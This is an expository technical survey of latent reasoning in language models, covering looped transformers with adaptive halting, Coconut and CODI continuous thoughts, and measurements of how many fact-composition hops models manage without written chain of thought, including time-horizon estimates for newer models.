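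The best results for adaptive stopping come from TaH2, a method by You and colleagues. These results are averages over ten benchmarks for models with 1.7 billion parameters. After each loop, a small network called the decider chooses whether a token should continue. During training, the model measures whether one more loop would improve the prediction, and the decider learns from the result. The main model trains on the loops that the decider chooses, so it adapts to stopping early.

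| Model | Computation per token | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no loops | 1.00 | 37.7 |
| Ouro's design, always 2 loops | 1.91 | 37.3 |
| TaH2, always 2 loops | 1.99 | 39.4 |
| TaH2, always 4 loops | 3.97 | 40.3 |
| TaH2, up to 2 loops | 1.21 | 40.6 |
| TaH2, up to 4 loops | 1.47 | 40.9 |
| TaH2, up to 8 loops | 2.37 | 42.5 |

With at most two loops, the adaptive model used less than a third of the computation of the model that always ran four, and it scored higher. It still outscored the standard model by 3.2 points at 4 billion parameters and by 2.4 points at 8 billion. These results suggest that adaptive stopping can work well if the model and its halting rule learn together, though joint training can also go wrong, as it did with Popescu and colleagues' gates. TaH2 trains its decider on measured improvements, which may explain why it did better.

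Comparisons between halting rules are easy to distort because the result can depend on how the thresholds are chosen. Pagadala compared Ouro's gate with a small added classifier, using thresholds meant to lose at most one point of accuracy. When only the estimated loss had to stay below one point, the gate saved 2.2% more of the four-loop budget than the classifier. When the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range had to stay below one point, the classifier saved 5.3% more. The classifier had no measurable advantage over an untrained test like Huginn's. On Social IQa, which was not used to choose the thresholds, the classifier stopped too early and lost 3.3 points of accuracy.

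### Waiting for the slowest token

Pagadala's savings are estimates from stored results, because Ouro's released code runs all four loops and then picks which loop's output to use. Skipping loops is harder when a server generates many texts at once. The server processes one token from each text in a shared batch, and the batch has to keep running until the token that needs the most loops is finished.

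This is why the second model in Wu and colleagues' table averages 2.8 loops per token but runs 4.4 for a batch of 32. At 4.4 loops, its advantage over the model without a gate almost disappears. With a threshold that preserves prediction quality, the larger Ouro skips about a tenth of its loops when each token can stop separately, but only about 1% in a batch of 32.

A server that handles one text at a time avoids the wait, but stopping early leaves gaps in the KV cache. A token that stops after two loops has no keys and values for the third, where later tokens may need to attend to them. Wu and colleagues' model did worse than the one without a gate when these entries were missing. Copying each token's last keys and values into the gaps restored nearly all of the model's lead.

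Zhu and colleagues found that variable depth also hindered reinforcement learning for Ouro, because fast text-generation software assumes a fixed number of layers. They tried generating with all four loops and choosing the stopping points afterwards, but performance didn't improve. Training with four loops throughout ran normally but didn't improve performance either, so variable depth may not have been the only obstacle.

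*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) describes a system that forms a new batch before every loop. Tokens leave the batch as soon as they stop looping, and tokens from other texts take their places. A token on its first loop can share a batch with one on its third because every loop uses the same weights. The gate makes each stopping decision one loop in advance to avoid delays while the system assembles the next batch.

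On Ouro, this achieved up to 99% of the speedup that the skipped loops allow. On Huginn, a simpler version that doesn't refill empty places achieved 83 to 96%. Refilling takes a lot of computation on Huginn because every token must also pass through its input and output layers. Layers outside the loop also limit the possible speedup. If a model loops all its layers and averages 2.5 loops instead of 4, it can run at most 1.6 times as fast. If it loops only four layers and has two unlooped layers on each side, a token passes through an average of 14 layers instead of 20, and the limit is about 1.4 times.

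## Feeding hidden states back in place of words

A written token carries only a small part of the model's final hidden vector into the next pass. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps the whole vector by feeding it straight back as the next input, without turning it into a word. The method is called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought", and each vector fed back this way is a continuous thought.

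### How Coconut works

Suppose the last layer produces the vector hₜ at position t. To write a token, a model uses hₜ to score the whole vocabulary, picks one token and looks up that token's input vector. Coconut skips all of this:

written chain: next input = embedding of the token chosen using hₜ

Coconut: next input = hₜ

A special token after the question starts this mode, and another ends it. The model then writes its answer in words. Hao and colleagues tried using a small classifier to decide when to stop, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well.

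Training starts from written solutions and removes their steps in stages. For a problem with the steps 20 ÷ 4 = 5, 5 × 3 = 15 and 15 + 2 = 17, the model first learns to write all three. In the next stage, one or two continuous thoughts replace the first equation, and the model has to write the other two and the answer. Further stages replace the second equation and then the third. The loss doesn't cover the thoughts themselves, so a thought only has to help the model predict the remaining text and doesn't have to encode the equation it replaced.

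Without this curriculum, Coconut solved 14.4% of GSM8K problems, fewer than the 16.5% the same model solved after training on answers alone. Training is also slow, because n continuous thoughts require n + 1 passes in sequence. A model can train on all the tokens of a written chain in parallel, since the correct tokens are known in advance.

### Comparison with written chains and loops

A written chain also leaves continuous information in the KV cache, but only the token goes back to the first layer. When one next step is only slightly more probable than another, a continuous thought could carry both, but in a written chain the model has to write one of them, and the next pass starts from that choice.

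A looped block reruns every position and adds no new ones, whereas Coconut adds one position per pass and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Each Coconut thought therefore takes about as much computation as a written token, but everything it feeds back to the first layer has to fit in one vector. In the cup puzzle, a looped model can store each merged rule at a different position, while a Coconut model would have to pack all the merged rules into a single thought or follow the ball one swap at a time.

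### Several paths in one vector

Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E, E to F and G to F. Which of F and G can a traveller reach from A? A written chain that follows one path must start with either B or C, and B leads only to the dead end D.

Now give each town its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. A thought can then hold every town reached so far as a sum:

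| Thought | Towns reached | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | a |
| 1 | A, B, C | (a + b + c) / √3 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | (a + b + c + d + e) / √5 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | (a + b + c + d + e + f) / √6 |

The dot product of the third thought with f is 1/√6, or about 0.41. With g it is 0, so the answer is F.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) calls such a sum a superposition and constructs a two-layer transformer that computes it. In the first layer, the marker at the end of each road copies the road's start and destination into separate parts of its vector. In the second layer, the current thought is the query and each road's start is a key. Their dot product is positive only if the thought already contains the start, so attention mainly brings in the destinations of those roads. Softmax also gives a little weight to every other road, so the feed-forward network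 removes towns with very small weights and makes the remaining weights equal.

This transformer solves the problem for any network if the number of thoughts exceeds the network's diameter, the largest number of roads on a shortest route between two towns. Its width has to grow with the vocabulary, because each town needs its own direction. The best known method for written chains takes on the order of n² steps for n towns, but nobody has proved that they need that many. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer is faster than continuous thoughts, with only about log₂(n) loops, but it also needs n³ blank tokens.

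### Do trained models search this way?

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about made-up categories ("every lorp is a zim") in which the model has to find a chain of up to six links to one of two possible answers. They also used ProntoQA, an easier logic test. These are the percentages correct for GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters:

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
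|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same curriculum, pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same curriculum, no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

Coconut beat written chains of thought by almost 20 points on ProsQA. Most of that gain came from its training curriculum, since a model trained on the same curriculum did nearly as well when it answered without continuous thoughts. On GSM8K, using continuous thoughts instead of pause tokens added 10 points.

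To test whether the model was exploring several paths, Hao and colleagues interrupted it after each thought and made it continue in words. In one puzzle, the most probable category after the first thought had a probability of 33%. After the second thought, a category on a different branch had a probability of 87%. A written chain that took the most probable category at each step would have followed the wrong branch. Still, this is weak evidence that the model was exploring several paths, because any model spreads its probability over several words when the next word is uncertain.

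Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the thoughts from Coconut models that had started from pretrained language models. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one point in four models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The final answer was already the leading candidate before the first thought and remained so throughout, whereas in a written chain the leading candidate was the next step until the end. These models had apparently learned to find the answer in a single pass and keep it through the thoughts that followed.

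The evidence for superposition is much better in small models trained from scratch. Zhu, Hao and colleagues trained a two-layer model on ProsQA puzzles of three or four links. It was almost always right with continuous thoughts. With written chains, a two-layer model scored about 75% and a twelve-layer model scored 83%. The first continuous thought attended about 50 times as strongly to links the search could use as to others. For the fourth thought, a link on the correct path got about eight times as much attention as the average link the search could use. Although the model was trained only on correct paths, its thoughts also resembled the categories on other branches.

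When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the thoughts from a similar two-layer model, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so removing the thoughts probably also disrupted the output in other ways. Accuracy also fell in a twelve-layer model trained from scratch, from 91.2% to 34.1%, so a lack of layers can't be the whole reason these models rely on their thoughts. The researchers suggest that a model pretrained on text learns to settle on one token in its last layers, which destroys a superposition. They also found that wider vectors helped the models trained from scratch more than extra layers did, as one would expect if each candidate needs its own direction.

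Soft Thinking, which needs no training, feeds back an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the results were almost identical to those from feeding back the most likely token. The predictions were on average about as uncertain as a 95-to-5 split between two tokens, so the less likely tokens added little to the mixture.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped thoughts between questions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this changed Coconut's accuracy by at most 3.4 points, while swapping written chains lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points. But the researchers had used ProntoQA to train the models to use thoughts, and many MMLU questions need little reasoning, so the thoughts may not have been useful on this test.

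Other training methods give more favourable results. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) uses one such method and reports that, on word problems with several valid solutions, each thought reflected about three or four of the solutions on average. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 8 billion parameters, the thoughts had a similar geometry to written chains and that changing them could steer the model. Whether a model uses its thoughts therefore depends on how it was trained, and success on ProsQA alone doesn't show that it uses them.

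### Learning from a written chain

In Coconut's curriculum, a thought gets feedback only through the text that follows it. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the curriculum with distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the internal results of another. In CODI, the same model plays both parts. As teacher, it learns to write the reasoning and then the answer. As student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. In both cases, "The answer is:" comes just before the answer, and training pulls the student's hidden vectors at the colon towards the teacher's:

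loss = teacher's error + student's error + γ · average over layers of |h_teacher − h_student|

The vectors at the colon reflect the whole written chain, because the colon can attend to all of it. The teacher's chain omits the last step, because otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its vectors would contain less of the reasoning. Including the step lowered GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing the distillation term lowered it to 24.5%.

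On GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7%, almost matching the 44.1% for written chains, and was 2.7 times as fast. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written chains.

### The gap above one billion parameters

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, found that continuous-thought methods fall further behind written chains as models grow. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a second network during training to reconstruct each written step from the matching thought, and presents this as a remedy for Coconut's tendency to collapse with 8 or 16 thoughts. LOTUS is the looped model that Fan and colleagues propose.

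| Model | Answer only | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS | Written chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 19.1 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 28.8 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 38.3 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

The lead of written chains over CODI with SIM-CoT grew from 0.1 points to 2.3 and then 9.2. But on SVAMP, a set of easier word problems, both CODI versions beat written chains at 3 billion parameters.

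LOTUS adds 150 blank padding positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, and loops the whole model over them six times. Each block corresponds to one step of the written solution, and training requires every position in the block to predict its own token of that step after the last loop. The model processes all the positions in parallel, instead of producing thoughts one after another, and never writes the steps down when it answers.

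Without the training targets for the steps, the 3-billion-parameter LOTUS scored 63.3%, so the targets account for most of its lead over CODI with SIM-CoT. Using fewer loops or fewer positions per step also lowered the score. Versions trained with two loops scored 14.6%, those with four loops scored 52.6%, and one with six loops but a single position per step scored 49.7%.

LOTUS took 133 milliseconds to reason, compared with 339 for a written chain. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of bare equations, LOTUS was 6.9 times as fast as the written chain and about as accurate, scoring 68.1% to the chain's 68.4%. But the bare-equation chains average about 25 tokens, and six blocks cover 99% of GSM8K solutions. Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens on harder problems, and these experiments don't show that a fixed set of blocks could replace chains that long.

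### Fewer steps in theory

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) treats a calculation as a network of small operations. The network's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. A written chain of thought can carry out one operation per token, so the number of tokens grows with the network's size. Continuous thoughts and loops can carry out all the operations at the same depth together, so the number of iterations grows only with the depth. For example, merging eight cup swaps in pairs takes seven merges in three rounds, so it needs seven written tokens or three continuous thoughts.

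The saving requires wide vectors, because one thought has to hold every result from a round. Xu and Sato let the width grow polynomially with the input length n and allow a different model for each length. With O(log n) bits per number and on the order of (log n)ᵏ iterations, continuous thoughts and looped models can then solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ. Written chains with that many steps stay within TCᵏ⁻¹, because a constant-depth circuit can replace each stretch of about log n tokens. If TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, which is unproved, the latent methods are strictly more powerful with the same number of steps.

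In Xu and Sato's experiments, a looped model combined 64 rearrangements perfectly with six loops but failed with four, as expected if each loop merged them in pairs, since log₂(64) = 6. A model with written chains needed 32 steps and failed with 16. Xu and Sato used looped models because they were easier to train than Coconut, so the experiments don't test whether continuous thoughts reduce the number of steps as much.

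### What sampling adds

Saunshi and colleagues' proof that loops can replace written steps applies only to deterministic chains. Models usually choose written tokens at random according to their probabilities, which lets a written chain run a randomised algorithm. For example, to estimate how many settings of n switches satisfy at least one of a list of conditions, a model can write down suitably chosen random settings, check each one and calculate an estimate from the results. Coconut's thoughts are always the same for a given question, so they can't provide random samples.

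Xu and Sato proved that written chains can approximate some counts that deterministic latent methods can't, even with polynomially many iterations. Written chains can also choose solutions to some problems at random with nearly equal probabilities, which those latent methods can't. Both results assume that randomised algorithms can efficiently approximate some counts that deterministic ones can't. That assumption would be false if, as many complexity theorists expect, randomness never makes the difference between polynomial and longer running times. In tests on colouring a network at random, the written chains covered the valid colourings fairly evenly, while the looped model kept producing a small subset of them.

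Sampling also matters for reinforcement learning, which compares several attempts at each question, and for voting, which picks the most common of several answers. If a model's hidden reasoning is identical on every attempt, there is much less variety to learn from or vote on. Shen and colleagues list this as a limitation of CODI and suggest adding controlled noise. Continuous thoughts can be sampled too. The method in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) draws them from a learned probability distribution, so Xu and Sato's result against deterministic methods doesn't apply to it.

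## How many steps models compose without writing them

Loops and continuous thoughts add hidden steps to a model's ordinary layers. Researchers measure how many hops a trained model can manage in a single pass by giving it composed tasks to answer without writing any reasoning (the no-CoT condition).

### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often failed to combine two facts that they could recall separately, which Press and colleagues called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap by treating each hop as a function. For example, the first function might take a book to its author, and the second might take the author to a year of birth. Among books for which a model can name the author and give that author's year of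 birth, the gap is the share for which it gets the year wrong when the question mentions only the book. Counting only these books separates a failure to compose from missing knowledge. The paper found the gap in newer models too.

Correct answers are harder to interpret, because the model may have skipped the middle step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" without working out the year, because many training documents may mention both Johansson and the United States, and because it is a good guess for questions about host countries. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training.

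### When the first fact arrives too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examines how six open models, with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, process two-hop questions across their layers. One example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The researchers generated 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They dropped any question that a model could still answer with one part removed, which in this example is either the song's title or the word "performer". A model that can answer "Yoko Ono" from "the spouse of Imagine" may be answering the full question without identifying Lennon first.

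Biran and colleagues tested what a model had worked out by a given layer by copying a hidden vector from that layer into a second prompt, which led the model to name and describe whatever the vector represented. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 9 on average, at the last word of the first hop ("Imagine"). The final answer became readable at about layer 14, at the last word of the prompt. Between these layers, attention carried information from the earlier word to the later one. The researchers detected this transfer in 71 to 97% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly.

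They also examined questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. The bridge entity was readable in 41 to 78% of these cases, so the model had often completed the first hop. In Llama 3 8B, it became readable three layers later than in the successful cases, which may have been after the layers that store the second fact. But in two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so a late first hop can't explain every failure.

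Biran and colleagues tested the explanation with a method they call back-patching. They recorded a vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the vector at an earlier layer. The vector then went through the layers in between a second time, much as it would in a looped model. For 32 to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. These figures overstate what back-patching could fix in practice, because a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs of layers and the researchers couldn't tell in advance which pair would work. Still, the results suggest that the models often had the second fact in their weights but reached the right layers too early to use it.

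### Facts from separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts so that models could not have memorised the answers to the test questions. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included two-hop questions ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with answers, some with written reasoning and some without, to teach the models the task. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs.

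The models recalled the individual facts and combined them well when they could write down the middle step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two open models didn't even give the correct city a higher probability than a city from another question.

The order in which the layers store the facts doesn't explain this failure. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only the higher layers on the second, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also tried rewarding the model during training for representing the bridge entity in layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

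They suspect a mismatch between two representations of the bridge entity. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce a vector that makes it write "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the vector it gets by reading "Hay". If these vectors differ, the model can't use the result of the first hop to start the second. Writing the name down solves the problem, because the model then reads it back as an ordinary word.

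The models did combine facts in some easier settings. They did so when both facts appeared in the same training document, although a document that contains both Russ and Showing also lets the model link the two directly. They also did so when the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated pairs, where the model could attend to both.

In the clearest success, a model combined an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the claim that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, and it gave the real second fact correctly about 65% of the time. No document could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so the model must have composed the two facts. Researchers have not explained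 why it could do this with one new fact and one familiar one, but not with two new ones.

### Two, three and four hops on real facts

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, Redwood Research, January 2026) tested newer models on facts they already knew.

Most of Greenblatt's questions start with a fact that is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death, and use that number to select something else, such as a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the Nobel laureate for the year 1900 plus that number. One three-hop question asks for the flower of the state whose place in that order equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Few documents are likely to mention both Pushkin and that flower. Greenblatt also chose question types for which always giving the most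 common answer would score below 5%. He avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president" because a model may treat them as another name for Andrew Johnson, which would remove a hop.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's accuracy with filler fell by a little under half from two hops to three, and a second drop of that proportion would have put it at about 19% on four hops. Its actual drop was steeper, which suggests that the model lacks the capacity for another lookup, though the four-hop questions also combine different kinds of facts.

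The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Greenblatt had to force direct answers by writing the opening words of each reply. He marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong, and estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that undisclosed reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

Missing knowledge can't explain most of the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. But when it had to answer at once, it did worse than Opus 4, and its compositionality gap on two-hop questions was more than two thirds. Familiar facts were easier to combine. On a set of questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 with filler scored 52% instead of 31%.

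Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables listing every possible fact for each hop, so it only had to match text in the prompt. With the problem and tables repeated, it correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. This model can therefore perform four dependent steps in a single pass. Much of the difficulty with ordinary questions must come from retrieving facts from the weights, which the model may be able to do only in certain layers.

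Two questions that Leo Gao proposed in January 2023 show how much one extra dependent step can lower a model's accuracy. The first asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. The second asks which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. In both, the model can look up the two numbers in parallel and then add them, but the second requires another lookup that can't start until the sum is ready. Opus 4.5 got the first question right in all 128 attempts and the second in none. Gemini 3 Pro also always got the first right. It answered the second correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it.

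Larger sets of similar questions gave the same pattern. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when the answer was the sum and 7.3% when it was the name of an element, and Gemini scored 89.0% and 36.0%. The second set left out atomic numbers as starting facts, so the comparison isn't exact, but that difference is unlikely to explain drops this large.

### Measuring tasks by human time

Many tasks don't divide neatly into hops. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, therefore uses the time that people need to solve a problem as the measure of its length. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the same method to a newer model. The main part of the suite has about 30 benchmarks with short answers, including school arithmetic, competition mathematics, multi-hop lookup, chess and sudoku. After correcting the model's scores for guessing, the researchers fit a logistic curve, which can be written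 as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ)

Here t is the time a person needs, and a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A horizon of three minutes means that, according to the curve, the model can immediately answer half of the problems that take people three minutes. Every benchmark has equal weight, however many questions it contains. The researchers estimate the uncertainty by repeating the fit 10,000 times on resampled data, allowing for errors in the human times.

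OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The interval is wide partly because a problem's length poorly predicts whether a model can answer it immediately, as the scores on individual benchmarks show. In the table below, the first two columns of figures give the percentage correct. The last gives the median estimate of GPT-6 Astra's horizon on each benchmark alone, where its scores varied enough with task length to produce one.

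| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 100 | – |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM1K) | 84 | 97 | – |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 | 24 minutes |
| Multi-hop lookup | 63 | 100 | – |
| Grid patterns (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 | – |
| Harder grid patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 | 5.7 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London (moving pieces in the fewest steps) | 37 | 70 | 17 seconds |
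| Logic puzzles | 3 | 35 | 1.6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 | 1.5 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 | 28 seconds |
| Hashing (scrambling an input by fixed rules) | 4 | 20 | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3 | 15 | 15 seconds |

Astra answered all 1,000 lookup questions correctly, including those with ten hops. It nearly doubled GPT-5.5's score in competition mathematics. But it still failed most of the sudoku, hashing and KenKen problems, and it gained only six points on sudoku. Its horizon in competition mathematics is almost 100 times its horizon on KenKen, so a single figure for the whole suite doesn't show how widely its horizon varies between tasks.

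The two models also had different prompts. Astra's new prompt told it not to plan or check its work and to give the answer as its first token. The researchers found that this prompt helped draw out Astra's ability to answer directly, but they didn't retest GPT-5.5 with it. The prompt could therefore explain some of the difference between the models, though probably not the whole rise from 28% to 92%.

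### Ten invented benchmarks

Astra's high scores make its overall horizon hard to estimate. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the full suite, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Estimating where success falls to one half requires questions that the model begins to fail as the tasks get longer. Without enough of them, the fitted curve is almost flat. The curve for the short-answer tasks gives Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit. It also implies that Astra could immediately answer about 27% of problems that take a person 96 hours, which is hard to believe.

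The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of 500 problems each, assuming that the problems took people between 2 and 96 hours and that Astra got all of them wrong. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Removing every benchmark on which Astra's scores hardly varied gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards the tasks that Astra does best. The researchers think the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They note that the UK AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone. *Think Fast* had forecast a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

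A commenter asked what justified the zeros, since the curve fitted to the real data doesn't predict them. The researchers replied that the curve isn't informative when the model has saturated so many tasks. They added that Astra already does badly on much shorter problems, such as KenKen and sudoku, so it would surely fail at some very long ones. That is a good reason to expect low scores on long tasks, but it doesn't determine how many imaginary benchmarks to add, and the estimate depends heavily on the number. When the shortest imaginary tasks take two hours, these are the median estimates:

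| Imaginary benchmarks added | Median estimate of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes |
| 10 | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes |

The researchers chose ten to balance the ten saturated benchmarks, which is a reasonable compromise but not a measurement. They also calculated separate horizons for the 16 benchmarks where this was possible, with a median of only two to three minutes. This median leaves out the saturated tasks, including some on which Astra improved most, so it can't be fairly compared with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes. The improvement is much more certain than any figure in minutes, because Astra equalled or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 points higher on average.

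### New multi-hop questions

Rohan Subramani at first suspected that Astra scored well because it had trained on the test problems, so he wrote new multi-hop questions to check. He gave 24 prompts to Astra and to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times each, and neither model used any hidden reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

Four of the questions form a series. Each asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor for whom a capital city's airport is named. The easiest version names the city, Belgrade. The second describes Belgrade as the last capital that the Danube reaches, the third describes the Danube as the river that flows through Ulm, and the fourth describes Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. If counting the letters is one step, the questions take three to six steps.

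| Question starts from | Steps | Astra (% correct) | GPT-5.6 Sol (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| Einstein | 6 | 20 | 0 |

Astra scored about 40 points lower when it first had to retrieve Einstein's birthplace, even though that fact is well known. We would expect such a drop if the model were running out of layers. The 20% score on the longest question is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because most surnames have four to ten letters, and a model that guessed an element with an atomic number in that range would be right about one time in seven.

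Familiar facts again made composition easier. Subramani asked for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as a grain. The question identified the grain only through a country's national drink, and the country only through its flag. Astra answered correctly every time, and Sol did so 5% of the time. Subramani puts the limit at roughly four or five hops for Astra and two or three for Sol when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare. These estimates are impressions from a small set of questions, and his repeated attempts measure how reliably a model answers each question rather than how well it would answer similar ones.

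### What a higher score can mean

Subramani's new questions make it unlikely that memorised answers explain Astra's progress on multi-hop questions. They don't rule out memorisation in competition mathematics, where many problems and solutions have been public for years. A model can also both recall an answer and compose it from steps. Balesni and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues, which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has mechanisms that go through the bridge entity alongside others that skip it.

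More layers would let a model do more lookups, but this can't be the whole explanation. According to Subramani, Astra's serial depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and GPT-4 could hardly answer two-hop questions. Filler nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions without adding layers, so its existing layers could do more than they usually did.

Training might help a model use its layers better by making it find the first fact sooner, or by storing the same fact in several places so that a later layer can still retrieve it. Biran and colleagues' results make both plausible, since back-patching often corrected the answer when the model had found the fact too late. Outsiders can't run the same tests on Astra because OpenAI hasn't released its weights. Subramani suspects that looping helps, since it would give the model another chance to read facts stored in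 early layers.

A model can also answer longer problems by doing more work in parallel. If a prompt contains all the links of a ten-hop lookup, the model can join neighbouring links in pairs, as with the cup swaps, and finish in four rounds. A perfect score on ten hops therefore doesn't show that Astra does ten lookups one after another. Models may also approximate. When Greenblatt asked Gemini 3 Pro to add six recalled numbers, which typically totalled about 288, its answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time.

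The time a person takes to solve a problem doesn't show how much of the work has to be serial. People have to do nearly all of a calculation one step at a time, so a 20-minute mathematics problem may consist largely of separate parts that a model can do in parallel. Conversely, Subramani estimates that the multi-hop questions Astra gets wrong would take a person who knew the facts less than two minutes, far below Astra's estimated horizon. A horizon of 15 to 40 minutes therefore can't be converted into a number of serial steps.

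## When written steps help and when they hurt

Written steps help most when a question takes more dependent steps than the model can manage in a single pass. Many questions don't need a long series of steps, so written reasoning helps less with them. A long chain of thought also gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

### Mathematics, logic and everything else

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

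Researchers may prefer to publish on tasks where a method works, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets. These are the average scores:

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic (formal logic and algorithms) | 45.2 | 56.1 |
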